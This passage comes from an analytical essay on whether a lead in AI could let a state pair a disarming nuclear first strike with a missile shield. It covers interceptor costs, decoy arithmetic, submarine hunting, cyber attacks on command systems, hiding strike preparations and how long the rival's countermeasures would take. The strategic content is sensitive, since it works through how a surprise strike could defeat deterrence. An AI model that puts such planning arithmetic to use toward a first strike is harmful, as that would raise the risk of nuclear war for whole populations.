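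He also forecasts that a ground-based interceptor could cost about $3 million, down from $70 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could cut the present price to a quarter without AI. He points out that the interceptor's manufacturer makes a rocket that costs about $12,900 per kilogram to orbit, compared with about $2,900 for SpaceX's Falcon 9. So poor procurement may be a bigger problem than a shortage of cheap engineers. His forecast leaves out the silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. He suggests keeping several interceptors together to share that cost.

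The Pentagon's new interceptor does not show this trend yet. Each one costs more than half a billion dollars, including development. Pimpale would say that AI could remove this waste. But he admits that making hundreds of thousands of interceptors to a consistent standard depends on practical knowledge that factory staff acquire through experience and rarely write down. He considers this the largest technical uncertainty in his plan.

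### A hundred thousand interceptors in orbit

Pimpale's plan includes about 100,000 space-based interceptors, an enlarged version of the Brilliant Pebbles scheme. He estimates they would cost about $20 billion. Each would weigh about 1,000 kilograms and cost $100,000 to build, plus another $100,000 to launch on SpaceX's Starship at $100 per kilogram.

He reaches 100,000 by assuming that the defender needs 10,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile and wants to stop ten missiles fired from the same place. That is cautious compared with most other estimates. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute puts the number at 950 per missile, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025). Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* quotes Harrison's estimate that 1,900 would keep an average of two within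 reach of every point on Earth. At that rate, a defender with 100,000 interceptors could fire two at each of about 50 missiles launched together, far more than the 16 on a Russian missile submarine. Using the American Physical Society's figure for solid-fuelled missiles, which gives the defender 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, it could fire one at each of about 27.

So on paper the constellation is large enough for his purpose of stopping the missiles that survive a first strike. An interceptor that hits a missile in the boost phase also destroys its decoys before they separate. But it is unclear whether anyone can build an interceptor for $100,000.

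| Source of the price | Price of each interceptor | Price of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale, including launch | $200,000 | $20 billion |
| Brilliant Pebbles estimate of 1988, in today's money | $0.9–1.5 million | $90–150 billion |
| Preliminary estimates for mass production today | $5–20 million | $500 billion–$2 trillion |
| CBO, including launch | $22 million | $2.2 trillion |

Pimpale calculated the Brilliant Pebbles price from a government estimate for a system that nobody built. Finance.ua's *«Золотий купол» Трампа* gives the range of $5 million to $20 million. The CBO's price is for a much smaller order and would probably fall for a larger one, but it would have to fall by more than 99% to match Pimpale's.

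Launch is the obstacle whose removal depends least on AI. Launching 100,000 tonnes of interceptors would cost $160 billion at the $1,600 per kilogram that Pimpale gives for a Falcon 9, or $50 billion at the $500 that the CBO assumes for the next generation of rockets. AI might help engineers design reusable rockets or run them more cheaply, but SpaceX is already working towards lower prices without superintelligence. A rocket that lifted 100 tonnes at a time would still have to fly 1,000 times, plus 200 times a year to replace interceptors that fall out of orbit after five years.

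Most analysts expect the interceptors to determine the price. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reported this a year before the CBO found that launch would account for less than 5% of the cost. Launch accounts for half the cost in Pimpale's plan because he expects the interceptors to be very cheap.

Harrison doubts that the Pentagon will get beyond prototypes. In ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*, he says that space-based interceptors "do not scale with the threat" and can't compete with ground-based ones on cost per kill. The Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary* reports that Guetlein told Congress his office won't put them into production if it can't build them affordably. Pimpale's plan offers a way to meet that condition, but nobody has yet produced a working interceptor for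 close to his price.

### When would defence become cheaper than attack?

Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor and a $1 million missile assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. In the midcourse phase, the defender's cost for each additional missile is

*C* = *c* × *n* × *k*,

where *c* is the price of a shot, *n* is the number of shots at each object and *k* is the number of objects that might be the warhead. For one warhead and ten decoys that the defender can't tell apart, with eleven shots at each, the cost is $100,000 × 11 × 11, or $12.1 million. The defender would spend twelve times as much as the attacker.

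The next table shows how this cost falls as interceptors become more reliable and as the defender learns to rule out decoys. It uses the earlier standard of a 90% chance of stopping all 400 warheads.

| Chance that one shot hits | Shots per object | No decoys ruled out | Eight of ten ruled out | All ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11 | $12.1 million | $3.3 million | $1.1 million |
| 70% | 7 | $7.7 million | $2.1 million | $0.7 million |
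| 90% | 4 | $4.4 million | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 99% | 2 | $2.2 million | $0.6 million | $0.2 million |

Better interceptors alone would not turn the ratio in the defender's favour. Even if every shot hit, the defender would need eleven shots for eleven objects, costing $1.1 million. Perfect discrimination alone would also fall just short, at the same cost, but combined with a 60% hit rate it would be enough. With a 90% hit rate, the defender could afford to shoot at the warhead and one decoy, so it would have to rule out nine of the ten decoys.

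The defender could also save shots by firing in two rounds. With a 55% hit rate, it could fire three shots at each object and then eight more at any that survived. That would take an average of 3.7 shots per object and reduce the cost from $12.1 million to about $4.1 million. AI might help confirm the hits, but only if the sensors could detect them.

A more realistic missile price, such as the $20 million for another North Korean ICBM, considerably strengthens Pimpale's argument. The table assumes one warhead, ten decoys and 121 shots.

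| Price of each shot | Cost of 121 shots | Defender's spending per attacker's dollar, $1 million missile | The same, $20 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million (present ground-based interceptor) | $8.5 billion | $8,470 | $424 |
| $3 million (Pimpale's forecast for the same) | $363 million | $363 | $18 |
| $100,000 | $12.1 million | $12.10 | $0.60 |

At $100,000 a shot, defending against a $20 million missile would cost less than the missile, even if the defender couldn't recognise any decoys. A $3 million rocket with 30 kill vehicles could in principle provide shots at that price, although Pimpale's forecast was for a rocket with today's payload and excludes the cost of the silo. The cost ratio could therefore shift in the defender's favour, and people who treat decoys as a decisive objection have to explain why such prices are impossible.

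The defender's advantage would be fragile, though. Eight more balloons would raise the defender's cost to $20.9 million and make the ratio favour the attacker again. More warheads on each missile would do the same. Against a missile with four warheads and forty decoys, the defender would pay $48.4 million. A missile's payload is limited, but balloons are light enough to use little of it.

Pimpale also assumes that AI makes interceptors cheaper without making the rival's missiles cheaper. This may be roughly right for Russia, which he expects to depend on AI models several years behind the best. But China has its own AI industry, and if AI reduced Chinese missile costs by the same proportion as American interceptor costs, the ratio between them would not change.

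### Testing against an enemy who won't cooperate

Engineers already use computer simulations to test missile defences, and better AI could make those simulations faster and more detailed. AI could simulate millions of attacks, find errors in the software and suggest which flight tests would reveal the most. Cheap interceptors would also allow more flight tests. But a simulation contains only the decoys its builders have thought of, so it can't show whether a rival has designed a different one.

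It also takes many successful flight tests to show that faults are rare. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fault in each realistic test is below 5%, the defender would need 59 successes in a row, because 0.95^59 is about 5%. The American ground-based system has succeeded in only 11 tests. With interceptors at $3 million each, the defender could easily afford 59 tests, but they would need decoys like the enemy's to be realistic.

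Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit progress, citing Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If physical tests took a fifth of a programme's time, infinitely fast thinking could make the programme at most five times faster. Harrison told Defense One that maturing the technology in the prototypes now in development would neither prove nor disprove that it could scale with the threat. A successful test against one missile would be weak evidence of how thousands of interceptors would work together against hundreds of missiles.

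### Geist on computation and deception

Edward Geist of RAND thinks that even very powerful AI could not give commanders a complete picture of a war. He gives two reasons in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. First, the data may be wrong, and commanders need a theory that the data can't supply to decide which data to ignore. Second, combining more data takes more computation, and the amount required can grow faster than anyone can add computing power. Some calculations might take a billion years.

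Lin gives two replies to the argument about computation. First, the argument concerns the worst case, and many real situations may be easier. Second, a nearly best answer may be good enough for a commander, although finding one quickly often depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

Both replies work fairly well for missile defence. Suppose a defender has 44 interceptors and sees eleven objects. No computer could check all 11^44 ways to assign the interceptors, but if the objects look alike and every interceptor can reach every object, the defender can fire four at each. Tracking is manageable too, because objects coasting through space follow predictable paths. Comparing every pair among 4,400 objects would take about 9.7 million comparisons, which is easy for a modern computer. Fearon's claim that tracking would "almost surely" be computationally impossible is more plausible for large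 numbers of manoeuvring weapons than for ordinary warheads.

Deception is a harder problem for the defender. Geist expects AI to help those who deceive as well as those who search. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025) describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Geist thinks AI might help nuclear deterrence survive. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his position with the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible.

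Lin points out that a state knows its own weapons better than its enemy does and can test countermeasures against a simulated attack. He mostly applies this argument to finding missiles and submarines before launch, but it also applies to decoys in flight. A Russian engineer with a modest AI could compare a real warhead with a proposed decoy in a laboratory and adjust the decoy until Russian sensors could not tell them apart. A much better American AI might have to identify such a decoy the first time it encountered one.

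The best reply is that an attacker can't fake everything. A missile with its engines burning is hard to hide, every decoy takes up some weight and space, and a laser could reveal which objects are heavy. Pimpale adds that the state with better AI could answer each new countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. That is plausible when the leading state can observe the countermeasure, such as tunnels built to hide mobile missiles, but much less plausible for a decoy that stays inside a missile until the day of the attack. To deal with such decoys, the leading state would need to stop missiles before they release them, measure something the decoys can't imitate, or buy enough cheap interceptors to shoot at everything.

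## Would a missile shield be enough without a first strike?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* and Pimpale both combine the shield with an attack on the rival's forces, because shooting at everything would be much easier with fewer targets. Pimpale thinks the attack needs the shield just as much. He calls missile defence "what makes the whole scheme viable", because even a well-executed first strike would probably miss a few submarines, mobile launchers or missiles that had already left their silos.

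Winter-Levy and Lalwani's three routes are destroying the weapons, disabling command and control, and intercepting what the rival launches. All three reduce the number of warheads that arrive, and the reductions multiply:

arriving warheads = arsenal × share surviving the strike × leakage.

This calculation has no separate term for disabling the rival's command and control. Disabling it would mostly delay the rival's launch, which gives the attacker more time to destroy weapons and so reduces the share that survives.

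Suppose a rival has 600 warheads ready to fire. If 5% survive the strike and 10% of those get through the shield, three arrive. The table shows how quickly that number changes. The missed submarine in the table carries 64 warheads, the average for an armed Russian boat.

| Case | Warheads the rival can launch | Leakage | Average number arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield alone | 600 | 10% | 60 |
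| First strike alone | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Both | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Both, but the strike misses one more submarine | 94 | 10% | 9 |
| Both, but the rival launches a third of its warheads on warning | 220 | 10% | 22 |
| Both, but the whole shield fails | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Missed submarine and failed shield | 94 | 100% | 94 |

To let only three warheads through without a first strike, the shield would need a leakage rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the figure in the table. A first strike would also help the shield in a way the formula leaves out, because the rival's remaining forces would retaliate in a weakened and uncoordinated way. If each warhead travelled with ten decoys, the defender would have 330 objects to shoot at after a first strike, instead of 6,600.

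A shield alone is more plausible against a small arsenal. If North Korea had 50 ICBMs with one warhead each, a defence with 1% leakage would have about a 60% chance of stopping them all. Stopping every warhead without a first strike is at least imaginable in that case, but hardly so against the larger arsenals of Russia or China.

The average of three warheads also doesn't show the risk of a much larger failure. Missing one submarine would leave the enemy all of its missiles to retaliate with. If there were a 10% chance of missing a submarine and a 5% chance that a shared fault would defeat the whole shield, the chance of at least one of these failures would be about one in seven. Even if the attack succeeded and only three warheads got through, they could kill three million people, based on the American Physical Society's estimate of up to a million deaths from one warhead over a large city.

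### Finding every submarine

Submarines are the most likely to survive a first strike. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is nearly useless and forces searching for them depend mainly on sound. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, he said, so an attacker that missed even one submarine would probably not achieve any meaningful victory.

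The attacker has to find all of the rival's missile submarines at sea at about the same time. If it had a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would have an 86% chance of finding all of them if there were three, but only a 60% chance if there were ten. To have a 99% chance of finding all ten, it would need a 99.9% chance of finding each one.

AI could help find missile submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies in this debate and found that only one application would improve detection, which is using AI to process passive sonar (sonar that listens without emitting sound). Sanchez expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Warming may also be making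 submarines harder to find, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that it is shortening the range of underwater listening in most of the areas it studied.

Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* why better algorithms for detecting submarines have limits. A system that reacts to fainter sounds also raises more false alarms, and the background noise keeps changing. In the deep central South China Sea, it can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. The side being hunted can also confuse the system, for instance by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

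His main argument, though, is about geography. American missile submarines roam the open ocean, while Russia and China keep theirs mostly in "bastions", waters near home that their own ships, aircraft and sensors can protect. An American submarine searching a bastion risks detection the whole time. If the protectors would find the hunter at an average rate *a*, and the hunter would find the missile submarine at rate *b*, then

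chance that the protectors succeed first = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If the protectors' rate is three times the hunter's, they have a 75% chance of succeeding first, and they can raise that chance by adding sensors in waters they already control. Stefanick therefore expects new technology to help those protecting submarines more than those hunting them, and he expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

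But he assumes that Russia and China will improve their sensors roughly in parallel with the United States and its allies. A large lead in AI would make that assumption false. His work and Sanchez's are strong evidence that ordinary progress won't make the oceans transparent, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence might invent.

Others are less confident that submarines will stay hidden, even with ordinary progress. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns in its subtitle that the task of countering future detection "may be insuperable". Asia Times reports that a researcher named Stupples forecasts that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, on Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could cut a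 submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Black and Kaushal caution that such a system would need layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound.

Pimpale thinks several imperfect methods might work together without any single breakthrough, and that AI could speed up much of the necessary software. His biggest doubt is whether anyone could manufacture enough sensors, the same doubt he has about interceptors. His scenario has some precedent, since the United States tracked many Soviet submarines during the Cold War. But the attacker would have to mass-produce sensors as well as the shield's interceptors.

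### Silos and mobile launchers

Missiles on land are more exposed. States have protected them by putting them in reinforced silos or by moving them around. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press argue that more accurate weapons have made silos less protective, and that better sensors have made mobile missiles easier to find. They accept that a disarming strike was out of reach in the later decades of the Cold War, but think it has since become much more feasible.

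AI is well suited to looking for mobile launchers. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than analysts can read, and pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing could be used to train software to recognise them. Even an approximate location would help. In most public studies, the attacker destroys a launcher by bombarding the whole area where it might be, so a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

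The defender's countermeasures are mostly cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy trucks, and moving at night or under cloud. *Hide and Seek*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that tracking mobile launchers with radar satellites would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. It also finds that low-cost countermeasures, some already available, could defeat the satellites. AI might lower the price of tracking considerably, but that would not solve this problem. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, writes that earlier studies vastly underestimated the difficulty because they assumed the missiles' owners would operate them poorly.

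Launchers are still not safe. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's missiles continuously, but still concluded that their survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

Recent wars also offer some support for the view that a first strike could find and destroy a rival's missiles. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel's Operation Rising Lion greatly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and how Ukraine struck Russian strategic bombers. It argues that China's nuclear forces will be much more vulnerable in the near term than its number of missiles suggests, because China has concentrated on silos. But reducing a conventional missile force is easier than disarming a nuclear one, since a few surviving conventional missiles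 can't destroy a country. Even so, China and Russia both appear to think they are still vulnerable to an American nuclear first strike, according to CGSR's (2026) summary of a workshop on the strategic balance.

The feasibility of a first strike depends heavily on whether the rival expects it. Pimpale notes that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and their bombers at airfields, with only a handful of submarines at sea. The attacker would know where nearly everything else was. After an alert, the launchers would scatter and more submarines would leave port. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible option.

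The combined plan depends on catching a rival off guard, but it also needs a shield too large to hide. Winter-Levy points out that a state could start using AI to read its existing intelligence without anyone noticing, whereas rivals would see a massive missile defence being built. A constellation of 100,000 interceptors would take years of rocket launches, and a rival that watched it grow would have good reason to move its launchers out of their garrisons. Pimpale acknowledges that the strike would be much harder if the rival discovered the preparations, though he again expects the side with better AI to adapt faster.

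### Disabling command and control

If the rival's leaders couldn't see the attack or send orders, surviving weapons might stay where they were long enough for the attacker to find them. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that technological change has made command systems in particular less likely to survive an attack. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.)

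These systems have many backups, however. Lalwani says the American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy argues that AI wouldn't make much difference to those bunkers, because an attacker may already know where they are and the difficulty is destroying them.

He considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and also the hardest to assess. Breaking into networks is almost entirely computer work, so a lead in AI would produce a usable capability sooner than it would with satellites or interceptors. Nuclear systems run old software that almost certainly contains flaws. But states guard these networks more closely than almost anything else, and outsiders know very little about them. Delaney notes that states can physically separate them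 from outside networks, or "air-gap" them. Pimpale replies that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, crossed such a gap.

Even the attacker would have trouble knowing whether its cyber weapon would work. It would probably need access to the network long beforehand, and the rival might discover the intrusion, repair the flaw and put its forces on alert. Rehearsing on the real network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete intelligence. AI would also help the rival find and fix its own flaws, and nobody knows which side would gain more. Because a cyber attack might be devastating or do nothing, a careful planner could hardly count on it to replace interceptors.

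Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry "letters of last resort" from the prime minister. If a commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. The submarine could therefore still launch if an attacker cut every link between it and London, and the attacker couldn't know what the letter said.

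Russia's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, dates from the Cold War and is reportedly still active. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected the loss of the national leadership. Pimpale's more specific account, which is probably closer to the truth, is that Perimeter transferred launch authority to officers in a bunker, who then decided whether to launch. According to Colonel General Danilevich, a retired Soviet officer, the Soviet Union briefly considered full automation but judged the risk of accidental war too great.

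Pimpale recognises that killing the leaders has another drawback for the attacker. A government that had lost most of its weapons but few of its cities might prefer to negotiate, because firing its last missiles would invite further destruction, but its leaders can't surrender if they are dead. An attacker relying on a leaky shield would have good reason to leave alive someone who could decide not to fire those missiles.

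### Weapons that go around the shield

The calculation so far includes only ballistic missiles, but a rival could also deliver warheads by routes that avoid some or all of the shield.

| Means of delivery | How it avoids the shield | Main limitation | Could it replace ICBMs in large numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missiles | Fly low inside the atmosphere | Most need a ship, submarine or aircraft to carry them within range | Yes, given years to build them |
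| Bombers | Fly inside the atmosphere | Slow, and easy to destroy at their bases | Partly, for Russia |
| Gliding warheads | Manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere | Ride on rockets that orbiting interceptors could hit | Yes, if boost-phase defence is weak |
| Orbital bombardment | Could give very little warning | Needs many launches, and treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit | Unlikely |
| Poseidon | Travels underwater | Slow, and limited to coastal targets | No |
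| Smuggled devices | Cross the border before the war | Each one could be discovered | No |

Cruise missiles are the best candidate for getting around a ballistic missile shield, because several states already know how to make them. Ground radars have difficulty detecting a low-flying missile until it is close. Many modern air defences can shoot cruise missiles down, but covering every city in a large country would require a second shield.

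A rival could adopt gliding warheads with less change to its forces, since they ride on the same kind of rocket as ordinary warheads. They would avoid interceptors that work only in space, but not those that hit the rocket while its engines are burning. In *Orbital Vigilance*, Stone (2022) calls for satellites in several kinds of orbit to track such weapons and direct defences against them. A leading state might well solve the tracking problem with AI's help, but it would still need interceptors fast and agile enough to catch the gliders.

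The rival could undermine the attacker's plan by replacing only part of its force. Suppose it moved 60 of its 600 warheads to cruise missiles that the shield couldn't touch, and that 5% of every kind of weapon survived the first strike. Of the 540 warheads still on ballistic missiles, 27 would survive and about 2.7 would get through. All three surviving cruise missiles could get through as well, so moving a tenth of the force would nearly double the damage. This depends on the cruise missiles surviving the first strike, so they would add little on a bomber parked at a known airfield but could add a lot on a hidden submarine or truck.

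Russia's Poseidon drone can supposedly cross thousands of miles of ocean, but neither it nor smuggled bombs could match the hundreds of warheads that ICBMs can deliver within half an hour. These weapons might still deter a rival. Winter-Levy compares smuggling a small nuclear device to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, for which it secretly moved weapons deep into Russia. Three such devices in three cities might do as much harm as the three warheads that leak through in the combined case, and no missile defence could stop them. But to deter a rival, a state would have to reveal that the bombs existed, and the rival would then start looking for them.

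## How long would the edge last?

The leading state would gain a temporary edge only if it turned AI progress into a working missile defense faster than its rival adapted. That could happen because the leading state is unusually fast or, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, because the rival is slow for bureaucratic or political reasons.

### A timeline in months

Suppose the leading state starts building a shield in month 0 and has it working in month *F*. The rival notices in month *n* and needs another *a* months to restore its ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage. Then

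window = *n* + *a* − *F*,

and if the result is zero or less, the window never opens.

| Case | Shield works | Rival notices | Rival's answer takes | Rival cancels the shield | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary construction | Month 36 | Month 3 | 24 months | Month 27 | None |
| AI speeds up construction | Month 6 | Month 3 | 24 months | Month 27 | 21 months |
| Software gain that stays hidden until it works | Month 6 | Month 6 | 24 months | Month 30 | 24 months |
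| AI speeds up construction, but the rival has a quick answer | Month 6 | Month 3 | 3 months | Month 6 | None |
| Ordinary construction, but the rival is slow | Month 36 | Month 3 | 60 months | Month 63 | 27 months |

These numbers are only illustrative. In the first case, any construction time under 27 months would open a window, so AI wouldn't have to make construction six times as fast. Below that threshold, the window grows by a month for each month the builder saves and shrinks by a month for each one the rival saves. If the rival were slow enough, even a shield built at ordinary speed could open a window.

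### What the rival can see

Secrecy adds only three months in the table, because a shield built in six months gives the rival little warning anyway. Secrecy would matter much more for a slow project. If a shield took 36 months to build and stayed hidden until it worked, its window would last 24 months. But the slow parts of such a project are factories, rocket launches and satellites, which other states can watch.

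Software improvements are easier to hide than hardware, but a national shield also needs hardware that a rival can see, so secrecy would help a first strike more than a shield. A rival could still misjudge the shield, because counting interceptors doesn't reveal how well their software recognises decoys.

A rival may not need three months to notice a shield as public as Golden Dome. Russia and China can start responding long before it works. If a rival began a 24-month response a year before month 0, it would finish in month 12. A shield that started working in month 6 would then give its owner an edge for only six months.

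### How large are AI leads in 2026?

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains one reason such estimates vary. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so there is rarely a frontier model with exactly the lagging model's score. Comparing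 the lagging model with the next frontier model above or below it therefore overstates or understates the gap.

Other measures of the gap disagree more. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). Yet in a British–American test of cyberattack ability that July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026). Chinese models can therefore be close to American ones in general ability and still be far behind in a skill with military uses.

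Positions also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Chinese developers may fall further behind as the United States tightens access to advanced chips and American companies make distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the possible gap at nine months.

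An AI lead prolongs the edge by delaying the rival's countermeasures. Suppose the leader starts building a shield in month 0 and finishes in month 6, while China is seven months behind in AI. In month 7, China has AI as good as the leader had at the start. If it can then defeat the shield in six months, it finishes in month 13, and the edge lasts seven months. Whenever building and defeating the shield take equally long, the edge lasts as long as the AI lead.

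Building a missile shield and building the means to defeat it probably won't take equally long. If the shield takes a year longer, even with AI helping both sides, a lead of less than a year gives no window. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. For a missile shield, at least, the answer depends on this difference in building time, which no AI benchmark measures.

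Russia has little AI industry of its own, but it can download open-weight models that are only months behind the leading ones. It would still need the computing power to run millions of copies. Delaney makes the same point about China, which might be unable to compete even if it stole American models, because it has fewer chips.

### From better AI to more interceptors

AI might speed up its own development first. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this could happen if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Each improvement would then let the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, who would produce the next improvement. Estimates from past research suggest a good chance that this condition holds. Even if it does, other limits would slow the feedback loop.

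Eth and Davidson (2025) think automated research could make AI software improve three to six times as fast, and Tobias Sytsma of RAND uses their estimates in his economic model. Faster AI research would not speed up the construction of a shield by the same factor. Suppose 12 of the 36 months in the first case go on design and software, and the other 24 on building factories and making, launching and testing interceptors. If AI did the design and software work instantly, the shield would enter service in month 24, three months before the rival cancelled it. To finish in six months, the leading state would also have to do the physical work four times as fast.

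Large, complicated construction projects are slow today. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) gives 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Robots do not yet help much, since they succeed at only about 12% of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the Stanford index. But those who expect a short construction time are thinking of much better robots than those of 2026.

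Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, in which machines build factories that build more machines. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Shulman argues that the number of human workers would then stop limiting growth. Growth would instead depend on how quickly the machine economy could copy all its parts. Some complex organisms copy themselves within days, so a few months might be a conservative guess for a machine economy. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then machines would reproduce without them, and eventually factories would assemble products atom by atom.

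A simple calculation shows what this could do for a shield. Suppose factories start by making *r* interceptors a year and double their output every *d* years. After *t* years they have made

total = (*r* × *d* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*t* ÷ *d*) − 1).

The table uses Pimpale's figure of 100,000 interceptors and a starting rate of 1,000 a year, about two-thirds of the rate needed for the system the CBO priced.

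| Output doubles every | Time to make 100,000 interceptors | Window, if the rival cancels the shield in month 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 years | None |
| 12 months | 74 months | None |
| 6 months | 43 months | None |
| 3 months | 24 months | About 3 months |
| 1 month | 10 months | About 17 months |

Even if its factories doubled their output every three months, a state would only just beat its rival. A state that started with ten times the output would need about 15 months at that rate, so a large initial industrial base would help a lot. The calculation excludes the time needed to invent self-copying factories and build the first one.

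The interceptors would then have to reach orbit. Completing the roughly 1,000 flights in Pimpale's plan within six months would take more than five launches a day, from sites the rival could watch and perhaps attack.

Governments might also refuse permission for so much building. Shulman accepts that rich countries restrict the construction of homes, factories and power plants, but points to how quickly China and Dubai build. He expects some governments to become regulatory havens because machine industry would bring them enormous income, and others to relax their rules to keep up. This reply is good for ordinary industry but weaker for a missile shield, because a government would hardly put most of its interceptor factories in a small foreign country. It could, however, exempt its own weapons programmes from many domestic rules.

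The armed forces would still need time to learn to use the system. Winter-Levy doubts that this learning would speed up as much as the technology, especially when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation.

### How quickly could the rival answer?

Twenty-four months is a reasonable guess for how long some of the rivals' responses would take, but far too long for others. The times below are rough judgements, except the last, which is based on the pace of past programmes.

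| Answer | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Move launchers out of their garrisons and send more submarines to sea | Days to weeks | Protects weapons from a first strike, but doesn't get them through the shield |
| Load stored warheads onto existing missiles | Months, perhaps longer for silos | The shield's builder can plan for it |
| Add simple decoys | Months to a few years | Doesn't help a missile that interceptors hit while its engines are burning |
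| Build more missiles, launchers and warheads | Years | The leading state may build interceptors faster |
| Develop new kinds of delivery vehicle | Often a decade or more | Too slow, unless work has already begun |

Loading stored warheads would increase the number of warheads on Russia's ballistic missiles by roughly a quarter and could multiply China's deployed warheads many times over. But a careful builder would have planned for these stored warheads.

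Dispersal could matter more than a larger arsenal, because the most plausible plans combine the shield with a first strike. In the earlier example, 5% of a rival's 600 warheads survived the strike and three got through the shield. Adding a quarter to the arsenal would raise that to just under four. If dispersal raised the surviving share to 20%, twelve would get through. A rival could disperse its weapons within weeks, using launchers and submarines it already owns, though the attacker might by then be better at finding them.

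Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many useful countermeasures don't require AI as good as the leader's. A rival can drive its mobile launchers faster, for example, or use anti-satellite weapons in a crisis to open gaps in the leader's coverage. But fast-moving nuclear launchers have more accidents, and an attack on satellites could start the war the rival hopes to deter.

Pimpale agrees that a larger arsenal would work for the rival in the short term, because the leading state would have to expand its own forces until it was sure of stopping the added missiles. After that, the rival might pay more for each new silo than the leader pays for the weapons to defeat it. If his cost forecasts are right, building more missiles could remove the leader's edge only temporarily.

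### Could the window stay open?

In the earlier case, the shield works in month 6 and the rival defeats it in month 27. If the leading state starts an improved version at that point and again takes six months, the new shield works in month 33. The rival notices the work in month 30 and needs until month 54 to defeat the new shield. If this cycle repeated, the leading state would have a working shield for 21 of every 27 months. If it started each improvement six months earlier, it would always have one.

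For this to continue, the leading state has to stay faster than its rival, and there is a serious economic argument that it would pull further ahead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that, once machines can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers. Larger economies would then grow faster. In the essay's simplest model, output is

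*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose a rival starts out growing at 5% a year and the leader, with twice its output, at 10%. The leader's output would be three times the rival's after five years, six times after eight and eleven times after nine. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would stay at two.

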